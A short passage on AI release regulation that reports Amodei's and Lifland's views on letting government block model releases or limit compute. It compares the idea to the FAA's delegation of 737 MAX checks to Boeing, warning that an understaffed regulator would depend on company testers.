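Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, or even a company's internal use of a model, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that it should have this power, though he expects many problems. He thinks disputes over judgement are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but that giving the government this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. To slow AI down, he prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to settle whether a particular model is safe.

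Giving the release decision to an outside regulator makes it formally independent of the company, but the regulator also needs enough staff to do its own checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration had full power to refuse approval for Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had been under great pressure to compete with Airbus, and that the agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. An AI regulator with too few experts would similarly have to rely on the companies' testers, who would still be working to the launch date.
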